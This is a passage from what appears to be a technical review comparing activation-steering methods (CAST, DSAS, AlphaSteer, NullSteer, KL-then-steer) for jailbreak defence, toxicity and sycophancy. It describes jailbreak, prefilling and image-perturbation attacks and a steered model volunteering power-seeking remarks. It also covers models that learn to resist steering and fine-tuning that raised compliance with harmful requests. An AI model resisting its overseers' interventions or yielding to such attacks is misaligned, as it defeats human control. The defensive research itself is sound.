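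In the earlier experiment, the removed part raised truthfulness by 6.2 points when lengthened to match the kept part, which raised it by 7.4. This is further evidence that the directions SKOP removes can steer almost as well as the ones it keeps. They are worth removing because they do far more damage for the same effect and the original vector contains little of them.

Projection is less useful when the target behavior is closely related to the ability being protected. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways in which a model changes its answer. In the first, it gives up a correct answer because the user says "are you sure?". In the second, it corrects a wrong answer after reading a reference note. Steering against sycophancy should stop the first and preserve the second. On Llama-3.1-8B, unsupported pressure overturned 70.5%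 of correct answers on average across four datasets, and a reference note corrected 60.7% of wrong ones.

The two behaviours relied on many of the same neurons and attention heads, and their steering directions were positively aligned, so steering against one also steers against the other. Ma and colleagues made the two directions orthogonal before steering. On the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA, this made steering modestly more selective, mainly when they steered attention heads, and the gain depended on the model. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that some of the first behaviour can be separated from the second, though much less cleanly than an overlap with the word "imagine" can be removed.

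Projection also leaves the vector active on every prompt. When Luo and colleagues gave the pizza problem to the model steered with SKOP, it correctly calculated the total as $18, then added that precise financial transactions were a step towards the influence and wealth needed for greater sway in the world. This response counts as correct on the maths test, and its power-seeking remark adds to the measured target effect, although the user only wanted to know how much to give the delivery man.

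## Leaving unrelated inputs unsteered

SKOP's vector affected an answer about a pizza bill because it is added on every prompt. An engineer can instead try to make the edit zero or nearly zero on prompts unrelated to the steered behaviour. One way is to use a gate, which decides for each input whether to add the vector. Another is to replace the vector with a matrix that computes the edit from the current activation, fitted so that ordinary activations produce almost no edit. If either method worked perfectly, unrelated answers would not change, regardless of what else the vector contained or how strong it was.

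### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a gate from a second vector. Their method, CAST, keeps the usual steering vector v, here one for refusal, and adds a condition vector c that stands for a kind of prompt, here harmful requests. It has four steps:

1. Collect prompts of both kinds. A language model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and Lee and colleagues paired each with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public dataset.
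2. Run the model on all of them and average each prompt's activations over its tokens. At each layer, c is the direction along which these averages vary most.
3. Search over layers and thresholds for the rule that best separates harmful from harmless prompts.
4. When a user's prompt arrives, apply the rule once. If the prompt meets the condition, add αv at the steering layers for the rest of the answer.

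The rule uses the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto c, which works out as

s = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

The edit is then

h′ = h + f(s) · αv

where f(s) is 1 if s is on the chosen side of a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. With h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), s is 3/5, or 0.6, so a rule that steers above 0.5 would add the vector. An activation of (−3, 4) gives the same 0.6, because the formula drops the sign. (In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a squashing function, tanh, which they found more predictable.)

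The search in step 3 also chooses whether CAST steers above or below the threshold, and it chose below in three of the seven models. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, CAST checks layer 7 and steers when s is below 0.048. It therefore treats as harmful the prompts that are least aligned with the "harmful" vector, whether positively or negatively. Useful thresholds also varied a lot between models. They were roughly 0 to 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 in Zephyr. The gate is a tuned cut-off on one number, and the condition vector's name is a poor guide to which prompts fall on which side.

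The test used 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. Each cell below gives the percentages of prompts refused by the unsteered model, the model with the refusal vector always on, and CAST, in that order.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 100 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 96.4 / 2.2 |
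| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 0.6 / 46.0 / 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 93.3 / 86.2 | 5.2 / 89.6 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 / 99.3 / 88.2 | 0.2 / 94.8 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 98.0 / 83.3 | 1.0 / 91.8 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 99.1 / 83.3 | 2.4 / 98.6 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 84.4 / 86.7 | 3.0 / 80.6 / 3.2 |

Without the gate, the vector made most of these models nearly useless, and adding the gate removed almost all of that damage. The gate also weakened the target effect in six of the seven models. For Hermes 2 Pro, we can estimate the gate's error rates if we assume that its mistakes are unrelated to how a prompt responds to steering. Refusals of harmful prompts rose by 64 points with the gate and 78.7 without it, so the gate fired on about 81% of harmful prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 1.4 and 90.8 points, respectively, so it fired on about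 1.5% of those. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, but Lee and colleagues report refusal rates only at the threshold that the search picked.

Conditions can also be combined, so that a model refuses if a prompt is about hate speech or legal advice, or reversed, so that it refuses everything except one topic. Restricting a model to hate-speech prompts worked better than restricting it to legal-opinion prompts, because the hate-speech prompts were less like the other kinds, and distinct topics are easier to detect.

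### When the gate meets an unfamiliar prompt

These tests favoured the detector, because the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless training prompts, and the harmful training prompts were variations on questions from the benchmark that supplied the test. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested CAST on three other models and on prompts less like its training data. With CAST, all three models scored 0% on the maths problems of MATH and GSM8K, compared with between 44% and 96% without steering.

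Sheng and colleagues plotted the similarity scores for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that most of the maths problems fell on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal. The gate had learned to separate harmful requests from everyday instructions. Maths problems are neither, so the training data did not determine which side they would fall on. CAST also caused a model to refuse a request to summarise the plot of the television series *Breaking Bad*, after which the model produced rambling text about whether its refusal was an appropriate message.

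A score of zero looks more like the result of a bad threshold than a limit of the method, and a competitor chose these settings. Adding maths problems to the harmless examples would probably have fixed this failure, but it would not fix failures on other unfamiliar kinds of prompt. An engineer who tests only on prompts that resemble the training data would miss those failures.

The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured how conditional steering affects entanglement, the changes that steering causes in safety-related behaviours other than its target. Conditional steering often, but not always, reduced entanglement while keeping the steering about as effective.

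### A strength for each token

CAST makes one decision per prompt and then steers every token of the answer or none. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, let the strength vary from token to token. Their method, DSAS, multiplies the edit by a gate g between 0 and 1:

h′ = h + g(h) · αv

g(h) = logistic(u·h + b)

The gate g is a linear probe, like the one in dual steering, and it estimates the probability that an activation comes from the kind of text the engineer wants to change. If u·h + b is 3, g is 0.95 and the token gets nearly the full edit. If it is −3, g is 0.05. The gate never reaches zero, so every token's activation changes at least slightly. DSAS can also gate any other steering function by mixing the original activation with the steered one in the proportions 1 − g and g.

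Each steered layer has its own probe. For toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the probes on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral control sentences, which serve as a retain set. They averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic. With so few examples and so many dimensions, a probe can separate the two groups perfectly by fitting noise. They therefore reduced each averaged activation to its components along the five directions of greatest variation, and trained the probes on those five numbers.

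The control sentences are separate from the examples of the behaviour that steering should produce, which matters when that behaviour is narrow. If steering is meant to produce refusals and the only protected examples are refusals, none of them shows that the gate should leave a recipe or a poem alone.

If a probe learns nothing useful, its output stays near 0.5 and DSAS becomes ordinary steering at about half strength. This failure is milder than CAST's, since no class of prompt suddenly gets the whole vector. The probes are trained on unsteered activations, but in use, later layers receive activations that have already been steered at earlier layers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that this mismatch does little harm, because an activation that earlier edits have moved away from the toxic region gets a lower g and therefore a weaker edit.

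The DSAS experiments used three steering methods on Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 7B) and Gemma 2 (2B). A classifier scored the toxicity of the models' continuations, and side effects were measured by MMLU accuracy and by perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. α was varied from 0 to 10 to plot the full trade-off between toxicity and side effects. At a given toxicity, adding DSAS gave higher MMLU accuracy and lower perplexity than the same steering method without it.

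For the comparison with other conditional methods, each method ran at the setting that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3% of the unsteered score. The table gives the percentage of toxic output. LinEAS fits the edits for all layers together.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
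| Difference-in-means vector, always on | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Difference-in-means vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS, always on | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

A gate does not guarantee a better trade-off. On Gemma, the always-on vector beat both CAST and AlphaSteer. CAST left Gemma's MMLU score and perplexity almost unchanged, so it used little of its allowance, but it barely reduced toxicity. Its gate probably missed most of the toxic prompts, in which case a higher α would not have helped. On Qwen 7B, CAST was the best of the earlier methods, with no loss on MMLU (74.3% against 74.2% unsteered).

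DSAS outperforms the always-on vector most on the Qwen models, by 4 to 5 points. On Gemma the gap is only 1 point, because the always-on vector already performed well within the limit.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained the gate and the edit together. When they optimised only the target effect, the gates drifted towards 1 for every input, as in ordinary steering, because nothing in the objective rewarded leaving inputs unsteered. They had to add a penalty on how far the control sentences' activations moved, much like the penalties on a retain set in *CANS*. With the penalty, joint training did about as well as separate training, better on Gemma and a little worse elsewhere at the shared limit.

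Two other methods control more finely where the edit goes. GAPS sets a separate gate for each dimension of the activation at each step, and AUSteer edits only a few dimensions. Editing only a few dimensions doesn't by itself leave unrelated inputs unaffected, since the model may use those dimensions to process them too.

### An edit that vanishes on ordinary activations

AlphaSteer drops the separate gate. It replaces the steering vector with a matrix Δ, so that the edit depends on the activation:

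h′ = h + αΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be zero when the prompt is benign and to equal a refusal vector r when it is malicious. They build the first requirement into the matrix by writing

Δ = Δ̃P

Here P is a projection that removes every direction that benign activations occupy, and Δ̃ is a matrix that the method then fits. P maps any activation made up entirely of benign directions to zero, and Δ̃ times zero is zero, whatever Δ̃ contains. The directions that P keeps are called the null space of the benign activations.

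The procedure for one layer runs as follows:

1. Compute r, a difference-in-means vector between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each of about 14,000 benign prompts, and put these activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H.
3. Find the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is a direction in which no benign activation has any component. P keeps these directions and deletes the rest.
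4. Record the activations of 2,000 malicious prompts, and fit Δ̃ by regression so that Δ̃P turns each of them into r. A penalty on the size of Δ̃P discourages overfitting.

Here P acts on the incoming activation, whereas the projections in SKOP and COAST change the direction of the steering vector. The steering vector is still r, which may point along directions that benign prompts use.

Suppose activations have three components, and the benign ones, such as (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), all lie in the first two axes. HHᵀ for these two has rows (5, 5, 0), (5, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Only the third axis has an eigenvalue of zero, so P sets the first two components of any activation to zero and leaves the third alone. Let the malicious activations be (2, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 2), and let r be (2, −1, 1). P turns both malicious activations into (0, 0, 2). Leaving out the penalty, the regression has to turn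 (0, 0, 2) into (2, −1, 1), which fixes the third column of Δ̃ at (1, −0.5, 0.5). The other two columns don't matter, because P deletes whatever they would multiply. The finished matrix Δ has these rows:

(0, 0, 1)
(0, 0, −0.5)
(0, 0, 0.5)

| Activation | Edit Δh | Steered activation at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious (2, 1, 2) | (2, −1, 1) | (4, 0, 3) |
| Benign, in the sample (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
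| Benign, new (−4, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−4, 5, 0) |
| Benign, partly outside the plane (2, 1, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.1, 0.1) | (2.2, 0.9, 1.1 × 0.2 + 0.08) |

The last activation ends up at (2.2, 0.9, 0.3). The method's strength is that it leaves the new benign activation unedited, even though it looks nothing like the sample, because it lies in the same plane. However, a benign prompt whose activation lies 0.2 from the plane gets a tenth of the refusal vector, and a jailbreak at that distance also gets only a tenth.

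### When no direction is empty

With 14,000 prompts and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, benign activations have some component in almost every direction, so an exact null space would leave almost no directions for steering. Most of the eigenvalues are close to zero, however, and Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% as zero. P then removes the 40% of directions in which benign activations are largest. The edit on a benign prompt is therefore small but not zero, and the proof that benign activations stay unchanged holds only approximately.

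On Llama, between 96% and 99% of a benign test activation's squared length fell inside the deleted directions, depending on the layer. The part outside those directions still had 8% to 20% of the activation's length, and the edit multiplies that part.

Changing the share of eigenvalues treated as zero changes the balance between defence and utility, as these results for Llama show. Defence is the percentage of jailbreak attempts that failed, averaged over seven kinds of attack. Utility is the average of four scores: compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous (the XSTest benchmark), quality of answers to general instructions, and accuracy on the two sets of maths problems.

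| Share treated as zero | Defence | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8 | 67.4 |
| 30% | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 91.9 | 67.3 |
| 90% | 97.9 | 63.4 |
| 99% | 98.8 | 42.1 |

The unsteered model's utility is 67.1, so steering with this protection causes no measurable loss of utility up to 60%. Beyond that, P protects too few benign directions, and the method becomes more like ordinary steering.

### AlphaSteer's results

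The main comparison covers three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each cell gives defence, then utility. The always-on row uses AlphaSteer's refusal vector without the matrix, so comparing it with AlphaSteer shows what the matrix adds. Surgical is an earlier method that removes the part of the vector associated with false refusals and applies the rest to every prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
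|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Refusal vector, always on | 100 / 29.1 | 100 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
| Surgical | 82.8 / 59.3 | 80.3 / 53.5 | 42.1 / 59.2 |
| CAST | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer blocked more attacks and kept more utility than Surgical and CAST on every model, so those two comparisons hold even though the methods were not matched on target effect. When Sheng and colleagues raised the steering strength step by step, AlphaSteer's utility stayed level as defence improved, while that of the other steering methods fell. AlphaSteer's utility losses were 1.7 points on Qwen and 1.4 on Gemma. Compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a small leftover edit towards refusal should show up first, dropped by 1.2 to 2.8 points across the three models.

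The attacks in the test were of kinds that the malicious training prompts did not include, which makes the defence results more convincing. Some other attacks got through more easily, such as FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing characters or words. Against three of its four variants, AlphaSteer blocked no attempts at a strength (α) of 0.3 and at most 15% at 0.4. At the default of 0.5 it blocked 84% to 100%. The activations of the disguised prompts seem to lie mostly within the benign directions, so the edits to them are small and the defence needs a large α to magnify them. A large α also magnifies the leftover edits on benign prompts.

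The protection also extends to some kinds of prompt that are missing from the benign sample. When Sheng and colleagues removed all the maths from the sample, accuracy on MATH and GSM8K stayed within 2 points of the full-sample result on Llama and Gemma. On Qwen it fell by 4 points on GSM8K and 1 on MATH. The remaining 13,000 or so prompts evidently covered most of the directions that maths problems use. CAST, by contrast, was set up without any maths prompts and caused the model to refuse every maths problem.

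A smaller sample of benign prompts covers fewer of the inputs that should be left unsteered. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's utility fell from 67.3 to 52.9.

### Does AlphaSteer have too many parameters?

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues object that AlphaSteer is prone to overfitting when data are scarce, because the number of parameters in its matrix grows with the square of the activation's dimension. For Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix has about 16.8 million parameters per layer, while a DSAS probe has about 4,100. They add that AlphaSteer works with only one steering method, whereas DSAS works with many.

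The *AlphaSteer* paper came out before DSAS and does not answer the objection directly, but its formula weakens the part about parameters. The regression asks for the same vector r from every malicious prompt. Each row of Δ therefore solves the same regression, scaled by one component of r, and the whole matrix collapses to

Δh = (w·h) r

where w is a single list of weights. In the example above, w is (0, 0, 0.5). Of the 16.8 million entries, the regression really chooses only the few thousand numbers in w. AlphaSteer turns out to be a gated steering vector after all, with w·h as the gate. Its gate has no floor or ceiling, unlike that of DSAS, so an activation with a negative score would be pushed away from refusal.

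A few thousand weights are still too many to fit to a few dozen examples, which is why DSAS first reduces its activations to five numbers. P needs far more data than the regression does. Thirty-two benign activations span at most 32 of 4,096 dimensions, so a projection estimated from them would leave most of a new benign prompt's activation unprotected. The drop in utility at 3,000 prompts also suggests that P needs more data. I think the objection is right about small datasets but wrong about the reason, and it matters little to an engineer who has 14,000 benign prompts, which are easy to collect.

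Sheng and colleagues found overfitting when they replaced the regression with a more flexible model, a small neural network. Defence rose from 91.9 to 93.4, but utility fell from 67.3 to 56.1.

### NullSteer

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, extended the idea to models that take images as well as text. Attackers can make such a model answer a harmful request by altering an image, often too slightly for a person to notice. Their method, NullSteer, uses the same Δ = Δ̃P, with benign activations from pairs of images and texts. It also adds a regression term involving directions linked to the attack, which Zhu and colleagues estimate by masking the most influential parts of the image and recording how the activation changes. They say the term suppresses those directions, but the published formula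 pulls the edit towards them, so a sign may be misprinted.

The main comparison was with ASTRA, an earlier method that adapts its steering to the input. The table lists attack success under the strongest attack, then scores on ordinary inputs from two benchmarks of general ability, MM-Vet and MMBench.

| Method | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-v1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.6 / 19.4 / 35.9 | 53.6 / 32.6 / 72.9 | 76.4 / 49.1 / 78.0 |
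| ASTRA | 9.1 / 20.6 / 35.8 | 12.4 / 30.6 / 73.2 | 15.5 / 48.7 / 78.7 |
| NullSteer | 7.3 / 21.1 / 36.3 | 10.3 / 31.2 / 73.6 | 13.3 / 49.0 / 78.8 |

NullSteer did better than ASTRA in every comparison, but only by about two prompts out of 110 in attack success and less than a point in ability. Both methods kept nearly all of the undefended models' ability, except on MM-Vet with LLaVA, where NullSteer lost 1.4 points and ASTRA lost 2.1.

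The experiments provide little evidence that the null-space projection P preserves utility. Zhu and colleagues removed terms from the regression one at a time, but they report no run without P. They also found that utility stopped improving at around eight benign activations, whereas AlphaSteer needed thousands. Eight activations can protect at most eight directions, so either something other than the projection preserved utility, or the two benchmarks were not sensitive enough to detect the damage.

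### Inputs that do get steered

A gate doesn't change the steering vector, so the inputs it lets through still get every side effect. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues show this by steering a model away from the subject of bananas. Given the opening of a story about an old man and his sons, the model wrote about programming under ordinary steering but continued the story under DSAS, a gated method. On a maths problem about a monkey who eats bananas, DSAS removed the bananas, but with the difference-in-means vector it also made the monkey live in a text file. They had used twice the strength for the gated version, which was practical only because it no longer harmed the responses to unrelated prompts.

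This hardly matters for refusal, since a harmful request only needs to be refused. But the text can still break down, as in one example from Sheng and colleagues where the always-on refusal vector produced a string of half-words in response to an encoded request. Their grader could choose only between "reject" and "jailbreak", so some of that vector's 100% defence scores may count gibberish as refusals.

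A gate does not reduce side effects on the prompts it steers, and these matter much more when people want to read the steered answers. A model steered to flatter less should still give sound advice to a user seeking praise, but a gate applies the full edit to that user's prompt. If the engineer wants a trait in nearly every answer, such as plain language, a gate has few unrelated inputs to protect.

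## Training the model to tolerate steering

When a gate mistakenly flags a harmless prompt, that prompt gets the whole edit. Stickland and colleagues developed KL-then-steer (KTS) partly to limit the harm from such mistakes. KTS leaves the steering vector unchanged and fine-tunes the model so that the vector disturbs ordinary answers less.

### How KL-then-steer works

The training uses the KL penalty on a retain set, but it adjusts the weights instead of the edit. It repeats these steps:

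1. Take a batch of 16 benign conversations from UltraChat, a public chatbot dataset.
2. Draw a steering vector v from a collection made for different concepts, and draw a random strength α. On 12.5% of batches, use no vector.
3. Run the model being trained with αv added to its activations, and run a frozen copy of the original model without steering.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

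If p₀(x) stands for the original model's predictions on a text x, and p(x, αv) for the steered predictions of the model in training, KTS minimises

average over x, v and α of KL between p₀(x) and p(x, αv)

The engineer then steers the trained model in the usual way.

KTS adds a low-rank update, the product of two thin matrices, to each weight matrix and trains only those two matrices. A rank-1 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. One pass through 200,000 conversations took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

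Stickland and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the original model's written answers, but this worked less well than matching its predictions. A reinforcement learning version gave similar results but took about ten times as long.

Training includes batches without a vector to keep the model from specialising in steered activations. Without steering, the model scored 6.63 on MT-Bench when trained with these batches and 6.44 when trained without them, compared with 6.53 for the original model. With a more varied collection of vectors, the scores were 6.49 and 6.44 respectively. These gaps are small for a test of 80 questions. Stickland and colleagues used MT-Bench both to choose the best of the four settings and to report their main results, so the 6.63 is probably slightly too high.

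### Why the model does not simply ignore the vector

The objective rewards the model for answering benign prompts as it would without steering. A model that steering did not affect at all would score perfectly but would be useless to an engineer who needs to steer it.

Suppose one number in the activation measures caution, and the model refuses whenever it exceeds 1.5. Ordinary questions score 0, jailbreaks 1 and openly harmful requests 3. Steering adds 2, which raises jailbreaks to 3 and ordinary questions to 2, so the model refuses both. Training on steered ordinary questions has to stop the refusals at 2. It could do this by removing the caution number's effect on refusals, but then steering would do nothing and the model would also answer openly harmful requests. Or it could raise the threshold to 2.5, so that the model answers ordinary questions at 2 and still refuses steered jailbreaks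 at 3. Both solutions have zero loss on the training data.

Stickland and colleagues argue that jailbreaks lie outside the benign training data. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to resist the steering vector on jailbreaks, but the model could still learn to do so, which makes testing necessary. Without steering, their trained model gave in to 20.4% of jailbreaks, against 20.3% for the original, so training had not made it less cautious. With strong steering, attacks succeeded equally often on both models, so training had not weakened the vector's effect on jailbreaks either.

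Other experiments confirm that training a model on steered activations does not always make it resist steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes seven models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned to report when someone had added a steering vector. The best model detected up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from training. On PopQA, a factual question set, the models became easier to steer by 4 to 25 percentage points. The fine-tuning also raised compliance with harmful requests by 22 percentage points, even without steering.

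*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes another way resistance can arise. When steering pushed an answer off topic, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question with the vector still active. This happened in 3.8% of cases, and less often in smaller models. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of self-correction made it more common. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the same behavior could block steering that an engineer wants, because the model cannot distinguish a helpful vector from a harmful one.

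KTS is poorly suited to behaviours that should appear on ordinary prompts, such as plainer language, shorter answers or a warmer tone, because it trains the steered model to answer those prompts as before. If the training collection included a vector for plain language, the objective would directly train away its effect. Leaving that vector out might not be enough, because tolerance learned with one set of vectors can carry over to others. Reducing flattery is a mixed case, since people ask for opinions of their poems in ordinary conversation. KTS suits behaviours such as refusing jailbreaks, where the engineer can collect a large sample of prompts on which nothing should change.

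### What KTS recovered on Llama-2

The main test used Llama-2-7b-chat and a vector for caution. The two attacks were jailbreak prompts and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer. The multipliers are negative, and a larger magnitude means stronger steering.

| Model and multiplier | Jailbreaks that worked | Prefills that worked | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
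| Original, −0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| Original, −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original, −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KTS, 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KTS, −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KTS, −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At −0.75 the two models match on jailbreaks as well as prefills, and KTS recovered 27% of what steering had cost on MT-Bench.

At −0.5, the benefit of KTS depends on the attack used to match the models for safety. KTS let through 17.7% of jailbreaks, about as many as the original model at −0.75, and scored 1.76 points higher on MT-Bench. By this comparison, it recovered nearly all the loss. On prefilling attacks, KTS at −0.5 was only as safe as the original at −0.25, and its MT-Bench score was 0.19 points higher.

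The jailbreak test is the weaker basis for matching because steering barely changed its results. The strongest vector stopped fewer than 3 jailbreaks per 100 attempts. Changing the multiplier on the KTS model from −0.5 to −0.75 lowered the jailbreak rate by 0.1 points and the MT-Bench score by 1.26. Steering did change the prefill results, but that test has only 50 requests, so each 2-point difference in the table is a single request.

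Fine-tuning the model directly did better than either kind of steering. Stickland and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse one. They trained on 768 pairs, half of them about avoiding harm, in about 50 minutes. Without any steering, the resulting model let through 14.3% of jailbreaks and 78% of prefills and scored 6.43 on MT-Bench. KTS at −0.5 had the same MT-Bench score but let through more of both attacks. They accept that steering vectors are a useful addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement, but argue that steering is more flexible because an engineer can change the strength or swap the vector without retraining. KTS keeps that advantage only if one trained model tolerates many vectors.

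### The claim of 44% fewer jailbreaks

The best-known result for KTS is that the best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks while keeping helpfulness "almost on par" with the original model. Stickland and colleagues attribute this result to KTS combined with DPO, which they combined by merging the two weight updates without further training. The next table shows the results this claim could be based on, including two that use a rank-1 version of the DPO update, which stopped more attacks but did more damage.

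| Model and multiplier | Jailbreaks that worked | Change from 20.3% | MT-Bench | Change from 6.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTS, −0.5 | 17.7% | −13% | 6.43 | −1.5% |
| DPO, 0 | 14.3% | −30% | 6.43 | −1.5% |
| KTS with DPO, −0.125 | 13.5% | −33% | 6.30 | −3.5% |
| KTS with rank-1 DPO, −0.125 | 10.6% | −48% | 6.10 | −6.6% |
| Rank-1 DPO, −0.125 | 7.7% | −62% | 6.01 | −8.0% |

A 44% fall in jailbreak success would need a success rate of about 11.4%, which appears in none of the published tables. The main combination prevents a third of the jailbreaks, and the rank-1 combination prevents nearly half. The 44% may come from a run that isn't in the tables. Two other rows, KTS without DPO and DPO without KTS, have an MT-Bench loss of 1.5%, which would fit "almost on par".

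DPO also accounts for most of the safety in the combined results. At −0.125, DPO alone let through 13.4% of jailbreaks and scored 6.17 on MT-Bench. Adding KTS left the jailbreak rate unchanged and raised the MT-Bench score by 0.13. With the rank-1 update, adding KTS raised the score by 0.09 but also raised the jailbreak rate from 7.7% to 10.6%.

### KTS and prompt classifiers

An alternative to KTS is to steer only when a classifier flags the prompt. Stickland and colleagues tested two classifiers: a logistic probe on the model's activations and Llama Guard 2, a separate model from Meta that detects unsafe text. The probe flagged 67% of the attack prompts and 20% of the MT-Bench questions, while Llama Guard 2 flagged 70% of the attacks and none of the MT-Bench questions.

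| Prompts steered, at −0.5 | Original model | KTS model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% / 6.53 | 20.4% / 6.63 |
| All | 19.3% / 6.05 | 17.7% / 6.43 |
| Those the probe flagged | 19.6% / 6.43 | 19.6% / 6.59 |
| Those Llama Guard 2 flagged | 20.0% / 6.53 | 19.2% / 6.63 |

Stickland and colleagues describe the original model, steered only when Llama Guard 2 flags a prompt, as comparable to KTS without a classifier. The two score similarly on MT-Bench, at 6.53 for the original model and 6.43 for KTS. The original model lost nothing there because it was never steered on an MT-Bench question. But compared with no steering, this setup reduced successful jailbreaks by only 0.3 points, while KTS reduced them by 2.7.

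For the same reason, a stronger vector would not have lowered the gated model's MT-Bench score either. The table covers only −0.5, so it doesn't show whether a gate with a stronger vector would have stopped as many jailbreaks as KTS. Testing this would take little compute, and it would show whether the 12 hours of training are worthwhile for an engineer who already has a good classifier.

KTS should help most where the classifier is wrong. The probe misclassified a fifth of the 80 MT-Bench questions. Steering lowered the original model's score on the benchmark by 0.10 points and the KTS model's by 0.04. The smaller drop is consistent with KTS helping, but a difference of 0.06 on 80 questions is too small to be evidence that it did.

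### Transfer to sycophancy

Stickland and colleagues then steered the same KTS model against sycophancy, which here means choosing whichever answer the user suggests. They had trained the model with vectors for concepts that brought out harmful behaviour, so this experiment tested whether its tolerance carries over to a different kind of vector. They made the sycophancy vector from 40 pairs of answers to TruthfulQA questions and tested it on other questions from the same benchmark.

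| Model and multiplier | Chose the user's answer | Correct, with suggestion | Correct, no suggestion | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0 | 71% | 28% | 35% | 6.53 |
| Original, −1 | 41% | 37% | 37% | 6.45 |
| Original, −1.5 | 28% | 33% | 33% | 6.13 |
| KTS, 0 | 68% | 28% | 38% | 6.63 |
| KTS, −1 | 35% | 41% | 44% | 6.61 |
| KTS, −1.5 | 22% | 39% | 38% | 6.24 |

Training did not weaken the vector. At −1, it lowered sycophancy by 33 points in the KTS model and 30 in the original. Stickland and colleagues report a 45% reduction with KTS, but the reductions in the table are 49% at −1 and 68% at −1.5. Linear interpolation between the two steered KTS settings allows a comparison at equal sycophancy, where 28% of each model's answers follow the user. At that point, KTS gets about 40% of the questions right and scores about 6.4 on MT-Bench, compared with 33% and 6.13 for the original.

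This is better evidence for KTS than the jailbreak results, because the target effect is large and the lead holds at both strengths. However, the side effects were mild to begin with. The original model lost only 0.08 points on MT-Bench at a strength of −1, so KTS had little to recover. Adding a system prompt against sycophancy to the original model at −1.5 brought the share of answers that followed the user down to 9%, but accuracy also dropped to 23%.

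### Successors on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of KTS, and Llama-2-7b-chat dates from 2023. The closest successor is Supervised Transcoder Replacement, which Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *STR* on two Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They don't compare it with KTS, but its objective is the KTS objective with an added term.

STR retrains a single FeedForward step. It replaces the step with a transcoder, a sparse network like an SAE that predicts the step's output from its input. Engineers then steer by changing 256 of the transcoder's features, which Yu and colleagues choose for how well they separate examples with and without the target behaviour. They train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector on the sum of three losses:

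- with steering on, the model should give the target answer
- with steering on, its predictions on protected prompts should match the unsteered original's, as measured by KL divergence
- with steering off, its predictions should match the original's on all the training text

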